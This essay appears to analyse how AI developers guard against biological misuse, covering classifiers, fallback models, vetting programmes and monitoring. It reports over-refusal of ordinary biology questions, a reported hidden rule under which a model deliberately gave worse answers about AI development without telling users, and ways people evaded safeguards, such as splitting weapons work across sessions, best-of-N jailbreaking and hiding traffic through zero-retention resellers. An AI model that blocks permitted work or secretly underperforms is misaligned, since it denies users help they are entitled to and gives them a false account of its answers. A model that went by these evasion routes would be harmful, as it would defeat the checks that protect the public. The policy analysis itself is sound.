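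OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage filters by topic. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology or another restricted subject, while Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. If a pupil asks OpenAI's model how photosynthesis works, the classifiers may well pass the conversation to the reasoning monitor, which should find nothing wrong. Anthropic's probe should let the same question through at once. Biology is easier to recognise than a disguised weapons project, but filtering by topic sends a lot of innocent traffic to the second stage, which takes more compute and has to make all the difficult distinctions.

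The two designs have since moved closer together. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI bases some of its topic classifiers on the model's activations, and if any classifier flags a conversation, OpenAI sends it to the reasoning monitor. The monitor can then block practical help with tasks such as finding better ways to produce or alter a toxin or scaling up a restricted process, even when the model would have answered.

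OpenAI has used a reasoning monitor for biology since at least 2025, when it introduced one for o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s latest AI models have a new safeguard to prevent biorisks* gives the monitor's success rate in the company's tests as 98.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that people might try new prompts after being blocked, and that the company would still need human monitoring.

An outside test of Astra shows the trade-off more clearly. SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested the model's biology knowledge, gave the version with safeguards one set of requests it thought the model should refuse and one set of benign requests.

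| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests that SecureBio wanted refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of benign requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many of the unwanted requests as its predecessor, but blocked nearly five times as many benign ones. It still gave a substantive answer to about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused. Those answers may not all have been dangerous, since SecureBio noted in its earlier review of Sol that answers of this kind vary widely in risk. The one-in-six figure isn't comparable with the 98.7%, because OpenAI and SecureBio used different requests and different criteria for what should be refused.

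### Blocking almost all biology on Fable 5

In 2025, Anthropic first limited false positives, then caught as many dangerous requests as it could within that limit. For Fable 5, it prioritized wide coverage over precision so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to improve precision afterwards.

Fable also kept the older, narrow classifiers for weapons. The new, broader ones are meant to stop expert teams as well, who might never mention a weapon and might ask only for help that any good laboratory wants.

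A rule from decision theory helps explain why a developer might block so widely. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the harm from missing a harmful request, and F the harm from flagging a harmless one. Flagging is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. If a company thought a miss was a million times as bad as a needless flag, it should flag any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Fallback makes F smaller because the user still gets an answer, so it justifies a lower threshold than outright refusal would.

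However, M should include only the harm that the stronger model's answer would add. Answering a school biology question adds almost no harm, whoever is asking. Blocking such questions makes sense only if the classifier can't reliably tell them apart from dangerous ones.

Fable's first biology classifier apparently could not reliably tell harmless questions from dangerous ones. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside tester used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's safeguards blocked 43.

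| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore a chemical energy store after hard exercise. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the classifier was clearly blocking a great deal of basic science. The tester treated the figures as accurate only at the time of the test, since Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model. The figures also come from exam questions, and real users ask other things.

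In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, used to answer flagged questions. Opus 5 now answers the flagged biology questions. Legitimate users lose less under this change, but anyone with bad intentions also gets more help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies the arrangement on the ground that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable in biology. The gap varies by task, since Opus 5 slightly outscored even Mythos 5.1 in parts of the viral-shell test.

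After a question triggers fallback, Anthropic keeps the user on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The question stays in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back.

Software developers had a different problem because, in the outside tester's runs, Claude Code returned an error instead of an answer from Opus. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger automated job. When Claude Code did switch models, the switch could distort other people's measurements. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. Anyone testing Fable had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

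### The complaints and Anthropic's reply

Researchers objected within hours of the launch, but much of their anger was about a different restriction, which people have sometimes confused with the one on biology. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to a paragraph in Fable's 319-page system card, the model would deliberately give worse answers to requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. The biology fallback was visible to users from the start. Two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback to Opus.

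Others objected to the biology restriction itself. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." The complaint had more force because Anthropic had just announced that its protein designers, working with Mythos 5, had sped up parts of drug design by around ten times. It had also found strong drug candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. The public couldn't use the same underlying model for this work, though they could use it for almost anything else.

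Anthropic replied that it was working to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, and said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure is an average across sessions, so it doesn't address Neyshabur's complaint, which was about the small group of people who work on diseases.

In August the company made the better argument that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including the majority who never ask about biology. Releasing it with a crude classifier gave most people the full model immediately and left biologists with Opus, which they already had. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary restriction, but it gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts, because biologists fall further behind people in other fields who have the stronger model.

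### What changed in August 2026

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, describing benign uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The update took effect on Anthropic's own services on 6 August and was due to reach most of the cloud platforms that resell Claude later.

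People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork should now see far fewer fallbacks, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical tasks. Dual-use requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic intends to serve professional biologists through separate programmes for vetted researchers.

Anthropic blocks whole fields of research because it is often impossible to tell what a task is for from the task itself. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from scientists isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request from either project could look the same as one from someone planning harm, and a capable attacker would make a harmful request look like legitimate research.

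The classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely benign but close to a forbidden topic. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and the rationale is that a classifier is least reliable near the edge of such a topic. For instance, a student's question about why flu vaccines need regular updates is close to a question about how a virus could escape immunity. At launch, the margin covered nearly all of biology. The August update narrowed it, but Anthropic expects that some false positives will always remain.

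The constitution determines what counts as a false positive, because Anthropic uses the term for flags on content outside the categories it has chosen to restrict. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's dual-use question in a restricted category, it has worked as Anthropic intended, and the company doesn't count a mistake even though the researcher gets no answer. A classifier can therefore have a low false-positive rate and still block most of a virologist's work.

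Anthropic charges for a request even when a biology classifier blocks it before Fable has written anything. It also charges for early blocks for distillation and advanced AI development, but not for those in other categories, such as cybersecurity. The charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Someone looking for a gap in a classifier may send thousands of slightly different requests, and free refusals would make that search cheaper.

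Anthropic chose these categories because they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, so people should seldom be charged because of a mistaken flag. But a legitimate researcher who asks a dual-use question is also charged, and then pays Opus rates for the fallback answer. Anthropic credits part of the extra cost of switching models.

### What the 85% figure leaves out

The 85% figure is good news for most users, but it measures only how often the classifier intervenes. If almost every biology request fell back at launch, and people still ask the same kinds of questions, then about 15% of biology requests still fall back. That would be a modest nuisance for the public but a serious one for researchers if most of the remaining fallbacks are theirs, as the list of blocked topics suggests.

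The 85% reduction in fallbacks also doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one, because either of two changes could have produced it. Anthropic could have raised the threshold, which would probably let some dangerous requests through along with the harmless ones. Or it could have trained the classifier to tell the two apart better, which could reduce fallbacks without any loss of protection. The company describes a mixture of both, with a boundary that blocks less and a classifier that is better at subtle distinctions.

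Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests. Its announcement gives no detection rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how often the new one misses such requests or whether the old one missed fewer. They can't work it out from the number of fallbacks either, because harmful requests are too rare to change it noticeably. In the invented example with 100 harmful requests in 100 million, a drop in the detection rate from 95% to 85% would let ten more through, a difference too small to notice among 100,000 flags.

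A before-and-after comparison on one fixed set of harmful, dual-use and benign requests would settle most of this, especially if it included attempts to disguise the harmful ones. OpenAI published both of SecureBio's rates for Astra, so readers could see that stronger protection came with more needless refusals. Anthropic could keep its test requests private and publish only the percentages, which would help an attacker little.

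## Who may use the models with the biology restrictions lifted?

A doctoral student asking about her gene-therapy virus may write exactly what someone with a more dangerous virus would, and a classifier has little besides the text to tell them apart. Under trusted access, the developer gets around this problem by checking who an applicant is, where they work and what they plan to do. Approved applicants get a model with some restrictions lifted.

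Vetting changes every term in the rule for deciding when to flag a request. It lowers p, the chance that the request is harmful. It also selects people for whom F, the harm from a needless flag, is high, since a block hinders a vaccine researcher more than it hinders a curious pupil. Both are reasons to block less. But vetting also raises M, the harm from a miss, because a trained virologist with a laboratory could do much more with a dangerous answer than a novice. A developer that vetted carelessly and then lifted the blocks could leave the public worse off than if it had treated everyone alike.

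### What vetting can establish

Anthropic's *Identity verification* describes the company's general identity check, which isn't specific to biology. Users supply a selfie and a physical government ID, which an outside company, Persona, collects and holds. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs, student cards or employee badges. These requirements make impersonation harder. A government ID can prove its holder's name but not that they work in a laboratory, so the developer has to check the institution separately.

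Anthropic and OpenAI mostly approve organisations and rely on them to choose and supervise the individual users. They do this because organisations have addresses, publications and safety committees, which make them easier to check than people, and because organisations can watch their own staff in ways that an AI company can't.

Intentions are much harder to check. In an invented example, 100,000 scientists apply and ten of them mean harm. If vetting turns away eight of the ten, along with 20% of the honest applicants, about 80,000 people get in and two of them are dangerous. The share of dangerous users falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000, but vetting also shuts out about 20,000 honest scientists. The two who get through are also likely to be the best prepared of the ten, with genuine jobs and plausible projects.

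Genuine scientists have already caused concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. That is far from proof that they wanted a weapon, but Anthropic judged them by how they used the models, and being scientists did not exempt them.

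### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic announced this programme with Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that participants use the model with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and all its other safeguards stay in place. An approved biologist can therefore get help from Mythos with drug-design work that Fable would pass to an Opus model.

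Some checks seem to remain even in biology. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article from a consultancy for life-sciences companies, quotes a statement in Anthropic's technical guide that Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers covering the same categories as Fable 5. The consultancy takes this to mean that the same kinds of request are reviewed, but the threshold for blocking them is different. The article also quotes Microsoft's description of Mythos 5.1 as having "full cyber and bio capabilities", which could mislead a new participant.

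In early September the programme was a very small, invitation-only trial, and Anthropic had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then, though Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The government's exact role is unclear from the announcement. Officials may have helped write the criteria, or they may approve each participant. By the time Mythos 5.2 replaced Mythos 5.1 in November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply.

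When a university is approved, only members of the workspaces its administrator selects can use the model. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes the procedure its verification programmes share. Anthropic issues a grant to the organisation, and an administrator then attaches it to a workspace, a separate area of the organisation's account with its own members. Some programmes exclude the default workspace, so the administrator has to create a new one and add the approved users. Some also limit the number of users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, every workspace with the grant loses access until the number is back within the limit.

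So the doctoral student's university needs a grant, and an administrator has to put her in the right workspace. The grant doesn't apply if she sends her question from another workspace.

How much a biologist gains from special access depends on the task. A common first step in drug development is designing a binder, a molecule that attaches to a chosen target in the body. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders for 12 targets and sent them to outside laboratories, which found that nearly 50% worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. On a later 24-hour test of binder design, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, a model from the class below, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A biologist without special access therefore loses little on this task unless Opus's safeguards block the work, in which case she loses a great deal.

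Neither payment nor an academic post is enough on its own to gain access. Anthropic has offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, through a plan that requires the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution to verify their position. But Anthropic told researchers in biology and chemistry that they would still be limited to Opus models for now. A professor of virology could therefore verify her position and receive a free subscription, but still not be admitted to the programme that would help her most.

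### OpenAI's three routes

OpenAI's plans for trusted access seem to date from around the release of ChatGPT agent in 2025. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted version of OpenAI's services for select institutions with service agreements. In it, OpenAI concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. The company now has separate access routes for its general models, for a specialised biology model, and for people building defences against disease.

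| Programme | Model | Who can get access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude Mythos | Vetted life scientists (only US organisations in early September 2026) | Approval by Anthropic, with US government involvement |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models | Vetted organisations | A suitable research purpose, controls on staff, prompt reports of misuse |
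| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind research preview | GPT-Rosalind | Eligible institutions | Public benefit, strong governance, strict control of accounts |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | GPT-Rosalind, with access sponsored by OpenAI | Qualified developers of defensive tools in any country | A project with clear public benefit |

OpenAI's first route covers the models its ordinary customers use. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation. The research must fit the institution's mission, so a hospital proposing a diagnostic test should meet this requirement more easily than a marketing firm would. OpenAI can request more documents before approval or any time after.

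OpenAI accepts many uses, from vaccine development and public-health work to regulatory compliance and supervised teaching. However, a customer may use the models only as described in its approved application, and must tell OpenAI if the information in it changes. OpenAI treats a false statement, or a failure to report a change, as a material breach of contract.

OpenAI also asks the customer to confirm that it has a way for staff to report misconduct, perhaps anonymously, and basic controls against insider threats, such as regular reviews of who has access and, "where appropriate", background checks. The customer must name someone responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme. It must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms, unless it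 is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

OpenAI reserves its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for the second route. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, it assesses applicants on beneficial use, governance and security. Institutions must give access only to people with a defined need, limit it to what they need, and withdraw it promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the form goes through a government ID check. OpenAI calls this a limited release, and some applicants may have to wait.

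Rosalind Biodefense uses the same model, but OpenAI sponsors the access and helps developers get started. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity among the first participants. Fourth Eon builds systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA by what a sequence would do, which could catch designs that aren't on any list of known threats. Developers of such systems have to study what makes a sequence dangerous, and a public model's safeguards would probably block much of that work. This is a good argument for having trusted access, because a uniform restriction would also hold back the people trying to stop an attack.

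OpenAI also gives selected US government and allied partners access to GPT-Rosalind for public health and biodefence. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes for possible treatments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has access for its project to produce vaccines within 100 days of a new threat.

### Small laboratories and researchers abroad

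These conditions are easier for large institutions to meet. A pharmaceutical company already has a compliance office, a security team and someone who can sign for the whole organisation. A start-up with five employees may have one person doing all three jobs. A doctoral student normally has no authority to apply on her university's behalf, however good her project is.

The conditions that are hard for small laboratories to meet are also the useful ones. An ID check can't reveal a plan to misuse the model, but a colleague who reviews access every month might notice that someone is using it at odd hours for work outside the project. Misuse could go on longest in a laboratory where one person works unobserved, so dropping these requirements for small laboratories would remove protection where there is already little. It would be better to let another institution oversee them, such as a university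 or a funder responsible for many groups.

Anthropic is more flexible in cybersecurity. Its *Real time cyber safeguards* says that people on paid individual plans can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, as can customers who reach Claude through other companies' platforms. Since October 2026 the programme has had three levels of access. Similar levels in biology could give a small laboratory help with a narrow set of tasks before it qualified for everything. A software company can often patch a flaw after someone exploits it, but an epidemic can't be fixed that way. This difference is a reason to allow less at the first level in biology, but it doesn't justify having only one level.

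When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, even a leading European vaccine institute could not have used the model, whatever its safety record, because the institute was not American. OpenAI's biodefence programme accepts qualified applicants globally, so a developer can consider foreign institutions if it wants to and the law allows it. Wider access matters for safety as well as fairness, since outbreaks often start in countries with few large research institutions, and scientists there may need help first.

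A developer can reply that it knows less about distant institutions and has fewer ways to verify their documents or act against someone who lies. These limits justify slower approval and perhaps more limited access at first, but they are a weak reason to refuse every institution in a country whose laboratories are easy to check.

### Who decides what counts as legitimate?

Forkast, a trade news site, framed Anthropic's plans for biology as a matter of "who gets to control the terms of access". For now the companies control those terms, with the US government closely involved in Anthropic's case. OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and its biology addendum sets out no procedure for appeal. A laboratory that builds a two-year project around one of these models takes a considerable risk of losing access before the project is finished.

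Anthropic also has its own interests in biology. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a new laboratory near San Francisco where the company plans to have Claude control robots. In June, Anthropic had started an effort to develop drugs for diseases that the pharmaceutical industry neglects. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, and the company says it isn't competing with drug and biotechnology companies. Deutscher thinks Anthropic may plan to license discoveries to them instead.

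Even so, Anthropic decides which outside biologists may use a model that its own protein designers already use. It could delay a rival's application, or favour a company that might later license its discoveries, and the applicant would struggle to tell this from ordinary caution. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done either. But a conflict of interest is a problem even before anyone acts on it, and the usual remedy is to have someone else review the decisions.

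Governments are an obvious choice to decide who gets access. They already regulate which laboratories may handle the most dangerous pathogens, and they may hold intelligence about an applicant that no AI company could obtain. They also answer to courts and legislatures. But one government's judgement is a poor substitute for an international one. US export controls made Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable soon after its June launch, and Anthropic then restored it, with the government's approval, to a set of US organisations. Foreign laboratories have no vote in the US, which may exclude them for reasons unrelated to biosafety.

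Governments may not be ready for the job either. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that they were underprepared for Claude Mythos in cybersecurity, and that policymakers tend to respond only after a release or demonstration surprises them. It recommends building the means to assure biosecurity before models reach a similar point in biology. A vetting body independent of any developer would help with access. A laboratory could apply once, use the result with several companies, and take any complaint to the body. The body would need good security, since a mistaken approval could give someone access to several models at once.

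### Stolen and misused access

Vetting also fails if an unapproved person gets into an approved account. In April 2026, news outlets reported unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations for securing their software. Anthropic kept the restricted programme and, before launching Mythos 5 in June, announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

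Growth on that scale makes another leak more likely even if every new member is trustworthy. If each of 150 organisations had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of losing control of an account in a given year, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. Whatever the true rate, the risk rises with the number of organisations. Opening a programme to small laboratories and foreign institutions makes it fairer, but also gives thieves more accounts to try to steal.

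Developers can limit what a thief gains from stolen credentials. Anthropic grants access to particular workspaces, so a password stolen from elsewhere in the organisation shouldn't open the model with the biology restrictions lifted. Its setup instructions also describe login sessions and access tokens that expire, so a copied token may soon stop working. OpenAI requires institutions to withdraw access promptly, which addresses the more ordinary risk that a researcher who left months ago still has a working account. The classifiers that remain active also apply to a thief, and Anthropic may find the misuse later in stored traffic.

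These measures do less against an approved user who decides to misuse the model. That person has the right workspace, a valid login and a project that explains most of their questions. OpenAI's 24-hour deadline starts only when the customer suspects something, and a careful insider may not make colleagues suspicious. So a developer shouldn't lift every biology check for everyone it approves. It can lift only the checks that would block the user's project, so that a cancer researcher who suddenly asks about spreading a respiratory virus still triggers one.

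It is unknown whether this happens often. When Anthropic announced the programme, it said it had enrolled its first participants but did not say how many. OpenAI names several early users of GPT-Rosalind. Neither company's programme pages give the number of applicants, the share rejected or the number of approved users later caught misusing a model. A breakdown of approvals by country and size of institution would show whether small and foreign laboratories really do worse. The misuse figures would be harder to interpret, because a count of zero could mean that the vetting works or that nobody has noticed the failures.

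## What do developers watch for after a single request has passed?

A careful user can make every request look harmless, so developers also examine what an account has asked over days or weeks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes a cybersecurity example from OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The company's own staff might ask either question, but the two together look more like preparation for a break-in.

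Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group later test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

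### How weak evidence adds up

In an invented example, one account in a million belongs to a dangerous project, and such an account is three times as likely as an honest one to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the odds that an account is dangerous to about three in a million, far too low to act on. If the account asks ten, and each counts as independent evidence, the original odds are multiplied by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 1 in 18.

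That is enough to justify a closer look but not an automatic ban, since 17 of every 18 such accounts would be honest. The method is also weaker than the calculation suggests. A virologist who asks one dual-use question will probably ask nine more for the same good reason, so the later questions add little evidence. Reviewers also need other evidence, such as a disguised location or a link to an account they have already banned.

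Developers can detect some attacks only by noticing repeated requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each version may look like a clumsy question, but hundreds of them from one account are easy to recognise. A developer may also learn about a new jailbreak weeks after people start using it. A developer that has kept past conversations can then search them for earlier uses and find out who got an answer.

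### From a stored conversation to a ban

Developers usually start reviewing past requests with an automated search, often using a stronger model than the one that checks live requests. Under the safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025, more powerful classifiers searched for jailbreaks after the fact, and outside firms monitored public forums and black markets for signs of them.

Investigators then use clues such as shared network connections to look for other accounts that belong to the same person or organisation. A human reviewer can read the flagged conversations together and judge whether they form a project. The developer may warn the user, restrict the account or ban it along with any linked accounts, and may share what it knows with other AI companies or the authorities. It can also use the conversations to improve its classifiers. While investigating weapons projects like the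 one in Yemen, Anthropic introduced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

This monitoring works only on traffic that the system records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous biology requests and the logging that would have flagged them for review. The setting applied to some 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on Anthropic's models.

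Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring as long as Sonnet 5 missed very little. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps it doesn't know about.

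In a second incident, contractors obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biology classifiers that block requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip after the access had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes.

### The cases found in biology

Developers have published very few cases of biological misuse. Anthropic describes five in its September 2026 report and believes that no company had published such evidence before.

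The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on this mosquito-borne virus. The proposed research aimed to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and would have taken place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that sold dozens of life scientists covert access to Anthropic's models in countries where the company doesn't offer them. The platform hid their conversations by using a service with zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't store prompts or answers. It later sent biology questions to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse.

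Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The investigation gave Anthropic useful information about the network, but the operator regained access within days. Its customers continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-retention agreements, and the chikungunya research went on with some editorial help from Claude.

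In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help was limited and mostly clerical.

The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. A customer of a different reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the work focused on weakening a virus. Two more researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mainly for medical purposes. The classifier let most of this through because it was designed to keep novices from making known weapons. One of the two told Claude to keep the identity of a toxin vague in progress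 reports for a national research programme.

Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region. A scientist in a supported country could have asked the same questions without breaking that rule, and might still have an account. All five cases involved people who evaded the regional restrictions. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These figures are little help in estimating how common misuse is among other users.

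The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes scientists using the models to develop biological weapons, but Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check its account against court records or published research. Anthropic's report has no section on chemical weapons. Its toxin cases come closest, because some toxins fall under both the biological and chemical weapons treaties.

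### The 30-day rule and its critics

Anthropic's requirement to store traffic on Mythos-class models took effect on 9 June 2026. It affected organisations with zero-retention agreements but changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations the company already kept. Under zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers but normally has no text to review later.

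According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored data by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

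A 30-day storage window would have covered much of the bird flu researcher's work at once. But if someone asks one question every two months, and none triggers a flag, the developer will never have two of the questions stored at the same time. Keeping text longer would let developers catch more of these projects, but it would also leave more confidential text for someone to steal or misuse.

The five biology cases don't test the rule, since none involved a Mythos-class model. The evidence from cybersecurity is better. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), the most grounded argument for retention is that attackers have used stolen accounts against the customers who own them. Anthropic reported catching several of these attacks only by looking across requests. In biology the argument still rests mostly on reasoning, though the chikungunya case shows that people with something to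 hide do seek out zero retention.

Many customers have legitimate reasons for not wanting an AI company to store their data. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain staff may see. If an AI company stores this material, the customer may have to change its contracts and notify its own clients. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says regulated firms couldn't adopt the models partly because of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That explanation is too broad, since the GDPR covers personal data and doesn't prohibit all storage, but the firms did have other obligations.

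In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Within a week, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to monitor its most advanced models without keeping business customers' data. Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Commercial pressure very likely played a part, but Anthropic had probably started work on the alternative before OpenAI's announcement, since it had consulted more than 100 customers on the design.

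### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the company's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can control the encryption keys and decide who has access. Automated systems check a rolling window of this traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities. They send any flag to the customer, whose staff investigate it.

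*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that each flag produces a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can retrieve the case from storage or feed it into their existing alert software. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the checks itself and the data never leaves its environment.

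Anthropic had hoped to make EFS broadly available in the autumn. It entered public beta in late November 2026, as Kovacs (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft Foundry is due later. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for the storage and lose some features, such as submitting requests in large batches and running agents on Anthropic's managed service.

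While they waited, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic later made a similar exception for some cybersecurity customers on Mythos 5.2. For almost three months, some organisations could therefore use its strongest models without Anthropic storing their traffic or running the new checks, although the live classifiers still ran. Anthropic presumably trusted these organisations, but it had called retention essential only weeks before.

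The design makes sense for a bank, which wants to know if a thief is using one of its accounts and whose staff can quickly tell whether an employee made the requests. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide the staff to review alerts. A security team that is good at spotting stolen passwords may have nobody who can assess a series of virology questions.

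EFS sends alerts to the customer, so it works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model. If the platform in the chikungunya case had used EFS, the people running it would have received the alerts and could have ignored them or learned what to avoid. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, so the safeguard depends heavily on how well Anthropic checks them. Anthropic is also working to support outside companies that resell Claude to eligible customers, which would put another business between Anthropic and the person asking the questions.

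### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related requests. The data can stay on the customer's systems, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys that the customer controls. The main difference is that OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal but not the conversation. A dishonest customer therefore couldn't simply suppress the alert, though OpenAI would have to decide what to do without reading the text. In August 2026, early customers were testing the system, and OpenAI planned a wider release and a technical paper for September.

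| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Who learns of a pattern across requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, older zero retention | Nobody, unless a conversation is flagged | Nobody can review the full text; Anthropic keeps classifier results |
| Anthropic, EFS | The customer | The customer |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | OpenAI, through a limited signal |

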